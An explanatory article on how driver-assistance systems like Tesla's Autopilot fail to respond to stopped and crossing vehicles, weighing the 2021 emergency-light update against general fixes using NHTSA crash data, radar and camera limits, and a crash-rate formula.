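# Scenario-specific patches and general fixes after driver-assistance crashes

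## How a driver-assistance system and its driver share the work of avoiding a crash

A driver-assistance system does part of the work of driving while the person in the driver's seat stays responsible for all of it. Engineers and regulators classify these systems using a scale from the standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both at once, typically on motorway-like roads in fair weather. The rule for Levels 0 to 2 on the chart printed in SAE Update (2022) is "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". A Level 2 driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any time.

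Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, closed its main investigation of Autopilot with a short summary, *ODI Resume* (2024). The summary defines Autopilot as two functions working together. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down or speeds up to keep a distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane.

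Tesla's more capable system is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, formerly FSD Beta. According to the owner's-manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, it attempts to drive the whole trip to a destination, including intersections, turns and roundabouts, on any type of road. It too requires a fully attentive driver. The names have changed under legal pressure. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing after the DMV found the term misleading. Tesla's manuals now group these functions under the name "Self-Driving". The NHTSA investigation concerned the system under its older name.

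In September 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent its cars software that detects flashing emergency lights at night. Other fixes followed. Such a fix may correct the weakness behind the crashes, or it may only prevent crashes in the situations where people had noticed that weakness. Telling which it does requires some understanding of how the car and driver avoid a crash together.

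### One approach to a stopped vehicle

Suppose a Tesla on Autopilot follows a van along a motorway at 65 mph, about 29 metres per second. The van changes lanes, and a stopped truck is 145 metres ahead. The Tesla will reach the truck in five seconds if it keeps the same speed.

A driver-assistance system first uses sensors to detect the car's surroundings. Current Teslas rely on cameras facing forwards, backwards and to the sides. The Model S manual, Tesla's *Autosteer* (2017), also lists radar and ultrasonic sensors. Rain, dirt, darkness or low sun can degrade the camera images.

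Perception is the software that turns the picture into objects, lanes and free space. Tesla describes FSD as building a model of the car's surroundings from camera inputs using neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. The software may leave the truck out of the model, place it in the next lane, or treat it as moving. Planning then computes a path and a speed from perception's output before the brakes act. If the truck is missing from the model, the lane appears empty, and the correct plan for an empty lane is to speed up again to the set speed.

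Tesla's own manual covers almost exactly this case. According to Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, cruise control may not brake, especially above 50 mph, when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way and a stationary one is in front. The same page has the opposite error too: the car may slow down for objects that do not exist or are not in its lane. The two pull against each other. Software that brakes on weaker evidence will miss fewer trucks and will also brake more often for nothing, which is a hazard to whoever is driving behind. Tesla describes the cruise control as a convenience, "not a collision warning or avoidance system". (Automatic emergency braking, which intervenes for a moment when a collision is close, is a separate function and counts as Level 0.)

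That leaves the driver to stop the car. Firm braking on a dry road slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so a stop from 65 mph takes about 60 metres. A driver who needs a second and a half to react travels another 44 metres before braking. If the truck comes into view five seconds away, a driver who is watching can therefore stop with about 40 metres to spare. If it comes into view only two seconds away, the same driver can only make the crash less severe, hitting the truck at about 57 mph with three-quarters of the car's original energy.

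NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 211 frontal-plane crashes, in which the front of a Tesla on Autopilot struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of them, the agency could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the crash. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. Among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

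These figures cover only drivers who failed to prevent a crash, so they do not show how often drivers fail. When a driver looks up and brakes in time, there is no crash for NHTSA to study.

### Driver monitoring

Since the driver is the last safeguard, a Level 2 system needs driver monitoring, which is the set of sensors, warnings and lockouts that keep the driver attentive. The older method checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Tesla's *Autosteer*, a manual page for older Model S cars in Hong Kong, describes software that infers this from a slight resistance as the wheel turns. If the software detects no hands, a light flashes, then flashes faster, and a chime sounds. If the driver keeps ignoring the prompts, the car disables Autosteer for the rest of the drive. If nobody takes the wheel, the car turns on its warning flashers and slows to a stop.

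Newer cars also have a cabin camera, which triggers a warning when the driver repeatedly looks away or holds a phone. Each lockout counts as a "strikeout". According to the US manual, five strikeouts suspend FSD for a week, while three suspend Autosteer according to the Hong Kong manual.

These devices measure attention only indirectly. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else, and NHTSA found that drivers in the crashes it studied had met Tesla's monitoring criteria at the time. The agency holds that monitoring should suit the particular system and what drivers expect of it, so a more permissive system needs stronger monitoring. A 2023 recall addressed Autopilot's shortcomings in driver monitoring.

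### Over-the-air updates and recalls

Tesla can change perception, planning and driver monitoring through over-the-air updates, which send new software to cars wirelessly. Most updates have no particular legal standing, but a recall does. The difference is more legal than technical, since the same software can be delivered either way.

A safety recall involves steps that an ordinary update does not. Under US law, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, the manufacturer then files a public report describing the defect, writes to owners within 60 days of notifying the agency, and provides a free repair, while NHTSA monitors whether owners receive the repair and whether it works.

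In October 2021, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla about the emergency-light update, which had gone out without a recall. The agency held that any over-the-air update that mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk needs a recall notice. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* that every carmaker sending such updates now risked being told weeks later that one had been a "stealth recall".

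Wireless delivery has a large advantage in getting recall repairs done. According to 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), a Chinese car-news service's report on an NHTSA recall conference, the agency oversaw nearly 900 recalls in 2025, covering more than 29 million vehicles, and about four in ten owners gave inconvenience as a main reason for leaving a recall repair undone. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said at the conference that over-the-air recalls usually reach high completion rates, and that NHTSA regulates them like any other recall. However, a completion rate measures only the share of cars that have received the remedy, and it is harder to establish whether the remedy prevents crashes.

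### A formula for the crash rate

The division of labour between car and driver fits in one line. Let i stand for a scenario, such as a stopped truck that comes into view when the vehicle ahead changes lanes. Then:

crash rate = Σᵢ hᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − sᵢ)

Here hᵢ is how often the hazard occurs, say per million miles with the system on; pᵢ is the chance that the system responds in time; and sᵢ is the chance that the driver responds in time when the system does not. Σ means adding up over all scenarios. We multiply the two brackets because a crash happens only if both the system and the driver fail to respond in time. NHTSA describes the same two failures in the frontal-plane crashes, where it says outcomes are often severe because neither the system nor the driver reacts appropriately.

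sᵢ covers only the occasions that the system has already missed, so the formula does not assume that the system and the driver fail independently. Their failures may well be related, since low sun that washes out a camera image can also dazzle the driver. In that case, sᵢ is lower than the driver's record in ordinary traffic would suggest.

The formula counts a crash at 57 mph the same as one at 10 mph, and it omits the harm done by needless braking. Its left-hand side is also hard to measure. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives data largely for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police report. The formula still helps identify which quantity a given repair could have changed.

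### From a patch to a general fix

A scenario-specific patch acts only when the software detects the circumstances of a known failure, or a cue for them. A general fix changes a cause that many failures share, so it should also prevent failures that nobody has yet reported. Most real repairs fall somewhere between the two.

| Where the change acts | Example | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|
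| One place | A lower speed at one mapped junction | Raises pᵢ at that junction only |
| One cue | Slowing for flashing emergency lights | Raises pᵢ where the cue is present and the software detects it |
| One function | Cruise control that responds better to stationary vehicles | Raises pᵢ in the scenarios that depend on the function |
| The shared perception model | Retraining the network that detects objects | Can raise pᵢ almost everywhere, and may lower it in places |
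| Supervision of the driver | Earlier warnings when the driver looks away | Raises every sᵢ |
| The roads on which the system may be used | Autosteer on divided highways only | Removes the hazards of other roads from the sum |

The restriction in the last row is already used in some markets. Tesla's Hong Kong manual allows Autosteer to engage only on divided highways with a speed limit of at least 70 km/h. Such a restriction requires no improvement in perception, and it covers even unforeseen hazards on the excluded roads. Drivers still face those hazards without the system, and they sometimes crash too, so the safety gain is the difference between the crash rates with and without the system on those roads.

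In an invented example, a car meets ten hazards per million miles, one of which is an emergency vehicle at night with its lights flashing. The system responds in time to 90 percent of each kind of hazard, and drivers avoid a crash in 95 percent of the remaining cases. The crash rate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05 per million miles. A patch that raises the system's success rate with the emergency vehicle to 99 percent lowers the crash rate to 0.0455, a cut of 9 percent, and even a perfect patch would cut it by only 10 percent. Raising the drivers' success rate from 95 to 97 percent for every hazard lowers the crash rate to 0.03, a cut of 40 percent.

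### Trust

p and s may not vary independently, as the arithmetic above assumes they do. Drivers come to trust a system that rarely fails, and a driver who trusts it has less reason to watch, so sᵢ may fall as pᵢ rises. Suppose the system in the example improves from 90 to 95 percent in every scenario, while the drivers' rescue rate falls from 95 to 90 percent. The crash rate is still 0.05.

Growing driver trust can more easily cancel the benefit of a narrow patch than that of a broad improvement, because the patch raises p in one scenario while the added trust can lower s in all of them. In the example, the emergency-vehicle patch loses its entire benefit if drivers' rescue rate falls from 95 percent to about 94.5 percent.

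It is less clear how strong the effect is in real traffic. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and concluded that Autopilot invited greater driver confidence because it had higher control authority (roughly, how much of the driving it will do) and was easy to switch on. NHTSA also thought the name encouraged over-trust. Autopilot resisted a driver's small steering corrections and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. These findings concern what makes drivers confident and do not include a measurement of s before and after an improvement in p. If anything, they suggest a worse possibility than the one in the example, because a name or an easy control can raise confidence, and so lower s, without raising p.

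## The 2021 emergency-light update and the crashes it could reach

Tesla released the emergency-light update in late September 2021, about six weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation. The public learned of it when a Twitter user noticed new wording in the online owner's manual for the Model 3 and Model Y, according to HotHardware's *Tesla Takes Action To Remedy Its Autopilot Accident Issues With Emergency Vehicles*. That wording remains the main public description of the update.

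### How the update works

The update slows the car only if the driver is using Autosteer at night on a "high speed road" and the software detects lights from an emergency vehicle. The car also shows a message about the slowdown, sounds a chime and reminds the driver to hold the steering wheel. It returns to its cruising speed once the lights have gone past or the software no longer detects them. The driver can cancel the slowdown by tapping the accelerator.

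Tesla then warns in the manual, "Never depend on Autopilot features to determine the presence of emergency vehicles." In the 2021 text and the May 2022 Model 3 manual, Tesla added that the car might not detect lights from emergency vehicles "in all situations". Tesla has dropped that phrase from the current Model 3 manual, which now states only that the car may not detect them. The four conditions are the same as in 2021.

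Jalopnik pointed out at the time that Tesla had not said how much the car slows, whether the lights have to be stationary, or why the feature works only at night. It guessed that the feature might be limited to night because flashing lights stand out less against a bright sky, and because sunlight reflecting off coloured surfaces might cause false alarms.

The size of the slowdown matters because the manual does not mention stopping for the lights. Suppose a Tesla going 70 mph detects flashing lights eight seconds before it would hit a fire truck in its lane, and the software never detects the truck itself. Without the update, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes firmly has about four seconds to notice the danger. If the update gently slows the car to 50 mph (an invented figure), the driver has about seven seconds and also hears a chime. If the driver still does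 nothing, the car hits the truck with about half the energy it would have had at 70 mph.

So the update, although a change to the driving software, may work largely by raising sᵢ, the driver's chance of responding. It gives a driver whom a chime can rouse more time to respond. However, under the rule for resuming speed, the car may start to speed up again on its way towards the scene if another vehicle briefly hides the lights. Tesla does not say how long the software waits before resuming speed.

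### What it leaves out

The update does not help with a stopped vehicle in daylight or an unlit one at night. It also does not cover other obstacles, such as a tractor-trailer turning across a highway. A Model Y struck one in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in a fatal crash that NHTSA describes in its closing report.

Flashing lights are only one sign of an emergency scene. In a letter of 31 August 2021, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla how its cars detected such scenes, and named flashing lights, road flares, cones and barrels, reflective vests, and vehicles parked at a protective angle. The update came out a few weeks later, and the manual's description of it mentions only the lights.

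Some cars did not receive the update at first. Not Tesla App's *Tesla is rolling out the ability to detect emergency vehicles* described the release as being in an early phase. The manual for newer Model S cars now includes the feature, so Tesla did extend it beyond the Model 3 and Model Y. The manual page for older Model S cars includes the warning about emergency vehicles but does not describe the slowdown. This suggests that those cars lack the feature, but the evidence is weak because Tesla's features also vary by market and software version.

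### The sixteen crashes

NHTSA's investigation began with eleven crashes, the first in Culver City, California, in January 2018 and the last in San Diego in July 2021. In each one, a Tesla struck a vehicle at a first-responder scene. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), which opened the investigation, notes that most of the crashes happened after dark and that the scenes had markers such as vehicle lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board.

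The agency revised the list in June 2022, when it upgraded the investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) drops one crash and adds six, for a total of sixteen. Three of the added crashes, in Orlando (August 2021), Petaluma (September 2021) and Desert Center (January 2022), happened after the investigation opened. Tesla had disclosed two more in response to an earlier request. The sixth, a November 2020 crash into a police vehicle in Texas, did not appear in a report under the agency's mandatory crash-reporting order until March 2022. That report came sixteen months after the crash, so other crashes may never have been reported.

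All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave only by ramps. NHTSA counted fifteen injuries and one death. Forward collision warnings went off just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. In crashes with video, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds.

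In most of these crashes, some part of the car's software detected an obstacle, but far too late, because of how the cameras and radar handle stationary objects. Flashing lights are visible from a long way off at night, so looking for them is a sensible way to try to gain a few seconds.

The update does not clearly cover every crash on the list. At least one of the sixteen, in Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, involved a crash attenuator truck, a road-maintenance truck carrying a crushable barrier to protect workers. Tesla has not said publicly whether its software would treat that truck's lights as an emergency vehicle's.

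### Why Laguna Beach came off the list

In May 2018 a Tesla hit a parked vehicle in Laguna Beach, California. NHTSA included the crash among the original eleven but removed it in 2022 because the parked vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on. The agency kept the crash in its broader analysis.

Removing the Laguna Beach crash makes sense if the subject is crashes at active emergency scenes. But if we group the crashes by what went wrong with the car and driver, it belongs with the others, because a Tesla using driver assistance ran into a stationary vehicle and the driver did not prevent it.

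The update relies on detecting emergency lights, so it cannot detect an unlit parked vehicle. When NHTSA took the Laguna Beach crash off its list, it removed a crash that the update could not have affected, so the update appears to fit the revised list slightly better than the original. There is no sign that NHTSA removed the crash for this reason, but anyone measuring a patch against a list of known failures should check what the list leaves out.

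### How much of the problem the update could reach

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes that initially appeared to involve Autopilot. It examined 446 in detail, using video, data logs and crash recorders. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's accounts, with video and logs for some.

| Category | Detailed analysis, Jan 2018 – Aug 2022 | Supplemental analysis, Aug 2022 – Aug 2023 |
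|---|---|---|
| Frontal-plane: the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 |
| Loss of control on a low-traction road | 53 | 92 |
| Driver unintentionally overrode Autosteer | 55 | 56 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 |
| Indeterminate | 66 | 65 |
| Other | none | 37 |
| Total | 446 | 510 |

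The sixteen crashes are 11 percent of the 143 frontal-plane crashes in the detailed analysis. They are 6 percent of the 266 crashes left after excluding those in which another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not properly involved, or the evidence was indeterminate.

The 11 percent is only a rough figure, partly because the list of sixteen crashes stops in January 2022, while the 143 run to August 2022. If the 143 had occurred at a steady rate, about 125 would fall within the list's period, and the share would be 13 percent. The rate probably rose, since Tesla kept selling cars and mandatory reporting began only in mid-2021. If a third of the 143 came in the last seven months, the share would be 17 percent. The two counts also use different definitions. NHTSA states that the frontal-plane category includes the first-responder crashes that prompted the investigation, but its report does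 not list the 143 individually, so an outsider cannot check that all sixteen are among them.

The update works only in low light, which brings the share back down. NHTSA wrote that most of the original eleven crashes happened after dark and gave no count for the sixteen. If "most" also holds for the sixteen, at least nine happened in the dark, which is 6 percent of the 143. Not all sixteen did, because HotHardware published a photograph of a daylight crash, credited to the Culver City firefighters. The update also requires Autosteer, while the opening summary states that the cars were using either Autopilot or cruise control. Cars that never received the update reduce the share further.

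A reasonable estimate is therefore that the update could reach about one in ten frontal-plane crashes, and quite possibly only one in twenty. That share is the most it could prevent. If it prevented half of the crashes it could reach, it would cut frontal-plane crashes by 2.5 to 5 percent.

The update looks more useful when measured by injuries than by deaths. NHTSA counted 49 injuries in the 143 frontal-plane crashes and 15 in the crashes at first-responder and road-maintenance scenes, which is 31 percent of 49. The share for deaths is one in ten. The two injury counts come from documents written almost two years apart and may not follow the same counting rules. Still, emergency scenes have people standing in or beside the road, so a crash there could plausibly injure more people than usual.

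The later crash data are not enough to determine whether the update worked. The detailed analysis contains about 31 frontal-plane crashes a year and the supplemental one contains 68 in a single year, but the share of frontal-plane crashes among all those NHTSA reviewed fell from 32 percent to 13 percent. Neither comparison accounts for miles driven or changes in crash reporting, and the agency did not say how many of the 68 crashes involved emergency vehicles.

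### NHTSA's request for a replay

A better test would be to work out what would have happened in the old crashes with the new software. NHTSA asked Tesla to do this in its letter of 12 October 2021. Under Request 3, Tesla had to assess "any changes to incident timing or outcome" for each crash on the August list if the update had been running, and include its supporting analyses. The list had twelve crashes, the original eleven plus Orlando. It still included Laguna Beach, so a complete answer would have covered at least one crash with no lights to detect.

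Answers to the letter's other requests would have supplied much of what the manual leaves out. NHTSA asked for a history of the update, including the incidents that led to it and any release in "shadow mode", in which software runs in customers' cars without controlling them. It also asked which cars had received the update, why others could not, and whether Tesla intended to file a recall. Tesla had until 1 November to reply or face civil penalties of up to about $115 million.

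No answer from Tesla to request 3 is public. Carrier Management (2021) reported that Tesla sent a partial response to the earlier August letter and asked for the whole response to be kept confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) confirms that a response in the investigation is entirely confidential and has no public version. The notice has the same date as the October letter, so it probably concerns a different response. Before NHTSA closed the upgraded investigation, its public file contained letters to Tesla and memos about confidentiality but none of Tesla's replies. The file also listed two associated recalls, both from 2023, neither of which concerned the emergency-light update.

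NHTSA says in its closing report that it examined Tesla's changes to Autopilot and met the company to discuss particular crashes and software releases, but the report gives no result for this update either. If Tesla did carry out the replay, the best estimate of which crashes the update could have prevented is in a confidential file.

### Crashes after the update

Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles after September 2021. The Desert Center crash of January 2022 is the first on NHTSA's list that clearly came after the release. (The Petaluma crash happened in the same month as the release, but NHTSA does not give the day.) NHTSA lists Desert Center as an Autopilot crash, but does not report the time of day, whether the Tesla hit a first responder's vehicle or a crash attenuator truck, or whether the Tesla had the update.

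The crash in Walnut Creek, California, on 18 February 2023 is more troubling because it seems to meet every condition in the manual. At about 4 a.m., a 2014 Model S going roughly 70 mph on Interstate 680 hit a fire truck that was shielding the scene of an earlier accident. Authorities quoted in Fox 5 DC's *Feds suspect Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash* said the truck stood diagonally across the lanes with its lights on, and Carscoops reports that other emergency vehicles there also had their warning lights flashing. The crash killed the driver and injured the driver's brother and four firefighters. ABC7 News' *Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash in Walnut Creek* (2023) reported that Tesla told federal regulators the driver-assistance system was on.

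It is unknown whether that car had the update. This is doubtful because the manual for older Model S cars like this one does not describe it. If the car did not have the update, the crash is evidence about how much of the fleet Tesla reached. If it did, the software either failed to detect the lights or slowed the car too little to prevent the crash. A trial might have answered the question, but Tesla reached a confidential settlement with the family less than two months before the trial, which was set for October 2026. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* adds that Tesla redacts the crash narratives in 99.9 percent of its filings with federal regulators, so outsiders have little other information.

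Just after midnight on 13 June 2024, a Tesla hit a patrol car in Fullerton, California. The patrol car had its emergency lights on and was blocking traffic after a fatal collision. The officer jumped clear, and the driver admitted to using a phone at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). The driver told police the car was in "self-drive" mode. ABC News' *Tesla driver tells police he was using 'self-drive' system* noted that police had not confirmed whether this meant Autopilot or FSD, or whether either was on.

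It is also unknown whether the Fullerton car had the update. Even if it did, the update may not have covered this crash, although the patrol car had its lights flashing and there were flares on the road around it. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Tesla in 'self-drive' mode crashes into Fullerton police vehicle* places the crash at the intersection of two avenues, which may not count as a high-speed road, and the manual describes the slowdown as part of Autosteer.

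These cases show that the danger remained, but not how often the update worked, since a crash avoided leaves no report.

### The case for the update

Tesla had the update in cars about six weeks after the investigation opened, whereas the recall that came out of the same investigation took until December 2023. Tesla may have begun work on the update earlier, and NHTSA wanted to know whether it had. The update was probably cheap, since it needed no new parts or workshop visits. If a company can prevent even a few serious crashes with a quick, cheap update, it has a good reason not to wait until it can repair the underlying weakness.

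The police officers and firefighters the update was meant to protect also had a strong claim to protection, because they have to work on the road and never agreed to rely on a stranger's driver-assistance system.

Flashing lights are a narrow cue but a useful one, because they mark a dangerous place. A car that slows for them is also safer for an officer on foot and for people in a wrecked car with no flashing lights of its own. A false alarm does little harm compared with sudden hard braking, since the driver can cancel the slowdown by tapping the accelerator. Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA accuses Tesla of avoiding recall* reported that early examples showed the feature performing as Tesla had described. A few successful examples do not establish a success rate, but they do suggest that the update was more than a gesture towards the regulator.

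The argument from speed is strongest for the first few months, but it does not explain why the feature still has the same limits almost five years later. Under the conditions in Tesla's current manual, the feature does not help a Tesla on Autosteer that approaches a police car at noon, even if all the police car's lights are flashing.

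## Why the cars failed to respond to stopped and crossing vehicles

A police car parked across a lane at noon is easy to sense because it is large, metal and well lit, so it returns a strong radar echo and stands out in a camera image. It is harder for the software to decide that it should brake for that echo or patch of the image, because almost everything else standing still near a road is harmless.

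### Why radar discounts things that stand still

An automotive radar measures how far away an object is, roughly in which direction it lies, and how fast the gap is closing. For anything fixed to the ground, the closing speed depends only on the car's own speed V and the angle θ between the direction of travel and the object:

closing speed = V cos θ

A car travelling at 65 mph closes on an overhead sign straight ahead at 65 mph, and on a post 30 degrees to one side at 56 mph. Barriers, bridges and lamp posts all lie on the same curve of closing speed against angle. Texas Instruments (2024) describes software for a blind-spot radar that estimates this curve and filters out the points on it as "clutter". A moving car is easy to pick out because it does not fit the curve, but a stopped truck does fit, so the software can filter it out too.

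A cruise control that strictly applied such a filter would never brake for a stopped vehicle, and some manufacturers' systems come close to that. Volvo Cars' manual page *Radar sensor* warns that the adaptive cruise control does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles. Another manufacturer's manual, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Understanding the Features of Your Vehicle*, warns that the cruise control will not react if the car ahead leaves the lane and the next vehicle is stopped.

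Radar also has trouble with height. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a company post about a planned radar upgrade, explains that a sign above a rise in the road, or a bridge where the road dips, often looks like an object on a collision course. By the time the car is close enough for the radar to distinguish them, it is too late to brake. A discarded drinks can may also look like a large obstacle because its hollow base reflects radar strongly.

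A truck driving across the road causes nearly the same difficulty as a parked one. Its sideways movement adds almost nothing to the closing speed, so while the truck is straight ahead, its echo lies close to the curve for stationary objects.

The Culver City crash of January 2018, the earliest on NHTSA's list, shows how late detection can be. The Tesla was following another vehicle in a carpool lane at 21 mph. When that vehicle changed lanes, the Tesla sped up towards its set speed of 80 mph. According to Consumer Reports, Autopilot detected the stopped fire truck 0.49 seconds before impact, from about seven metres away, and the car hit the truck at 31 mph.

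### What a camera has to recognise

A camera image contains far more detail than a radar echo. Software can use it either to recognise the object as a vehicle or to detect that something is blocking the road, whatever it is.

Early Autopilot cars depended heavily on recognising vehicles. NHTSA's 2017 report on a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, explains that their camera system used a chip from Mobileye and classified targets using a large collection of images of the rears of vehicles. Those images suit a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions. The report warns that a complex or unusual shape could delay or prevent recognition, and that the system would not treat the side of a tractor-trailer as a true target. A fire truck parked diagonally across two lanes also looks little like the rear of a car.

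Tesla's early updates added braking for stationary objects in the car's path, including objects that the camera could not identify as vehicles. However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car would brake for such an object only if both the camera and the radar detected it.

### The price of braking for everything

The reason for that caution is that harmless stationary objects far outnumber real hazards. Suppose a car passes 1,000 harmless stationary objects for every real hazard, and the software wrongly treats 0.1 percent of the harmless ones as hazards. The car then brakes falsely once for every real hazard it encounters. If the software also detects 90 percent of the real hazards, slightly more than half of its braking is unnecessary.

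Engineers can change the threshold, which is the amount of evidence the software needs before it brakes. The invented figures in the table show what might happen with the same ratio of harmless objects to hazards.

| Threshold | Hazards detected | Harmless objects mistaken for hazards | False brakings per 100 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.001% | 1 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Lenient | 99% | 1% | 1,000 |

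Better perception can improve every row of the table. Moving the threshold only exchanges one row for another.

Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce false braking while missing only a few more hazards. Suppose the camera and the radar each detect 95 percent of hazards and each mistake 1 percent of harmless objects for hazards. If their errors are independent, both will mistake the same harmless object for a hazard only 0.01 percent of the time, and together they will still detect about 90 percent of hazards. But if the camera has learned to recognise vehicles from the rear and recognises only 5 percent of trailer sides, the pair will detect at most 5 percent of crossing trailers, however good the radar is.

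Other carmakers faced the same problem. In 2011, an industry research project sponsored by NHTSA reported that none of the automatic braking systems it tested responded reliably to crossing vehicles. The report gave the risk of more false braking as one reason not to expect such a feature soon. After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers about their automatic emergency braking, and none said that its products up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. In the agency's track tests, a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

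The right threshold also depends on what the car does once the evidence crosses it. Software can start a gentle slowdown on weaker evidence than an emergency stop requires.

### When the lights hide the vehicle

Emergency lights may also make the vehicle carrying them harder to detect. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running video from seven commercial driver-assistance systems through four openly available object detectors. Two were Level 2 systems, one in a Tesla Model 3 and the other from an unnamed manufacturer, and five were simpler add-on devices. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores objects that score below a threshold.

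In the main experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, and police-style lights on the Civic were switched on halfway through. While the lights were off, the detectors recognised the car with steady scores above 0.9. Once the lights were flashing, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the four detectors they sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the same detector's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

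The team then checked whether the flashing itself was responsible. A light sensor pointed at one set of lights recorded about 1.3 flashes per second, and the detectors' scores rose and fell at the same rate. At 65 mph, a car travels about 22 metres during one cycle.

When the researchers filmed a parked car from five metres away as daylight faded, one detector's lowest score fell from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in the dark. Scores also depended on which lights were used. With a red-and-blue set, one detector's scores dropped below 0.4 in about a fifth of the frames, while a blue set had little effect.

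Feldman and colleagues tried three programs that track objects from frame to frame and might fill the gaps when a detector finds the car in only four frames out of five, but none made up for the lost detections. Tesla's software may handle gaps better. The researchers had no access to the detector in Tesla's cars and warn that the real causes of the crashes may differ from what they found. The study took only video from the seven commercial systems, so it did not test whether any of them would have braked.

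The team reported its results to NHTSA, which replied that it knew of some systems that had "not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present" in certain circumstances. It did not say which ones. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws.

The study makes it plausible that flashing lights contributed to some of the night-time crashes. They cannot explain every crash, because at least one of the sixteen happened in daylight and the parked vehicle in Laguna Beach had no lights on.

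### Detecting the lights and detecting the vehicle

Detecting emergency lights and detecting the vehicle under them are separate functions, and software can do one well and the other badly. Suppose a vehicle detector finds 70 percent of parked police cars at night when their lights are flashing, and a new light detector finds the lights on 90 percent of them. If the detectors' errors are independent, at least one will detect something in 97 percent of cases, up from 70 percent, but the vehicle detector will still miss 30 percent of the police cars.

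The two kinds of warning also lead to different actions. A car that has detected a vehicle in its lane can plan a stop in front of it. If it has detected only flashing lights, it has a reason to slow down, but its planning software still treats the lane as empty.

In this way, Tesla's 2021 emergency-light update could help without fixing the original weakness. The *PaniCar* results strengthen the case for the update, because vehicle detection may most need help in night-time scenes with flashing lights. They also make the update harder to evaluate, because a drop in crashes into emergency vehicles would not by itself show that the vehicle detector had improved. Engineers could judge that much better from how the cars respond when approaching unlit stopped vehicles.

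Feldman and colleagues also tried to fix vehicle detection itself by retraining detectors on night-time pictures with artificial emergency lights added, and by filtering out glare before the images reached the detectors. On real YouTube videos, average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for one detector, 0.63 to 0.81 for another and 0.49 to 0.56 for a third. Retraining without the filter lowered the third detector's average to 0.40, so the same treatment can help one network and harm another. The study measured only confidence scores for vehicles that were really there and did not count false detections, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain once engineers had set the threshold to avoid needless braking.

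### Tesla's plan to brake on radar alone

Tesla had tried to fix the underlying weakness five years before the emergency-light update. On 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway near Williston, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. That September, Tesla announced that version 8 of its software would make radar a primary sensor that could trigger braking without confirmation from the camera.

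The plan addressed false braking. The software would take in six times as many radar objects as before and combine snapshots taken every tenth of a second into a three-dimensional picture. At first the cars would only record stationary objects and log when they would have braked. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a "whitelist" of harmless objects and their locations. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly on radar alone. They would brake at full strength when the software estimated the probability of a collision at about 99.99 percent.

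With 1,000 harmless objects for every hazard, the software could be 99.99 percent certain that an object was a hazard only if the radar evidence was about ten million times more likely to come from a hazard than from a harmless object. If a whitelist of known harmless objects covered 99 percent of them, only ten would remain per hazard, and evidence 100,000 times more likely to come from a hazard would be enough. But the list cannot include a harmless object that arrived this morning, and if a truck stops under a listed bridge, the software must still distinguish the truck's echo from the bridge's.

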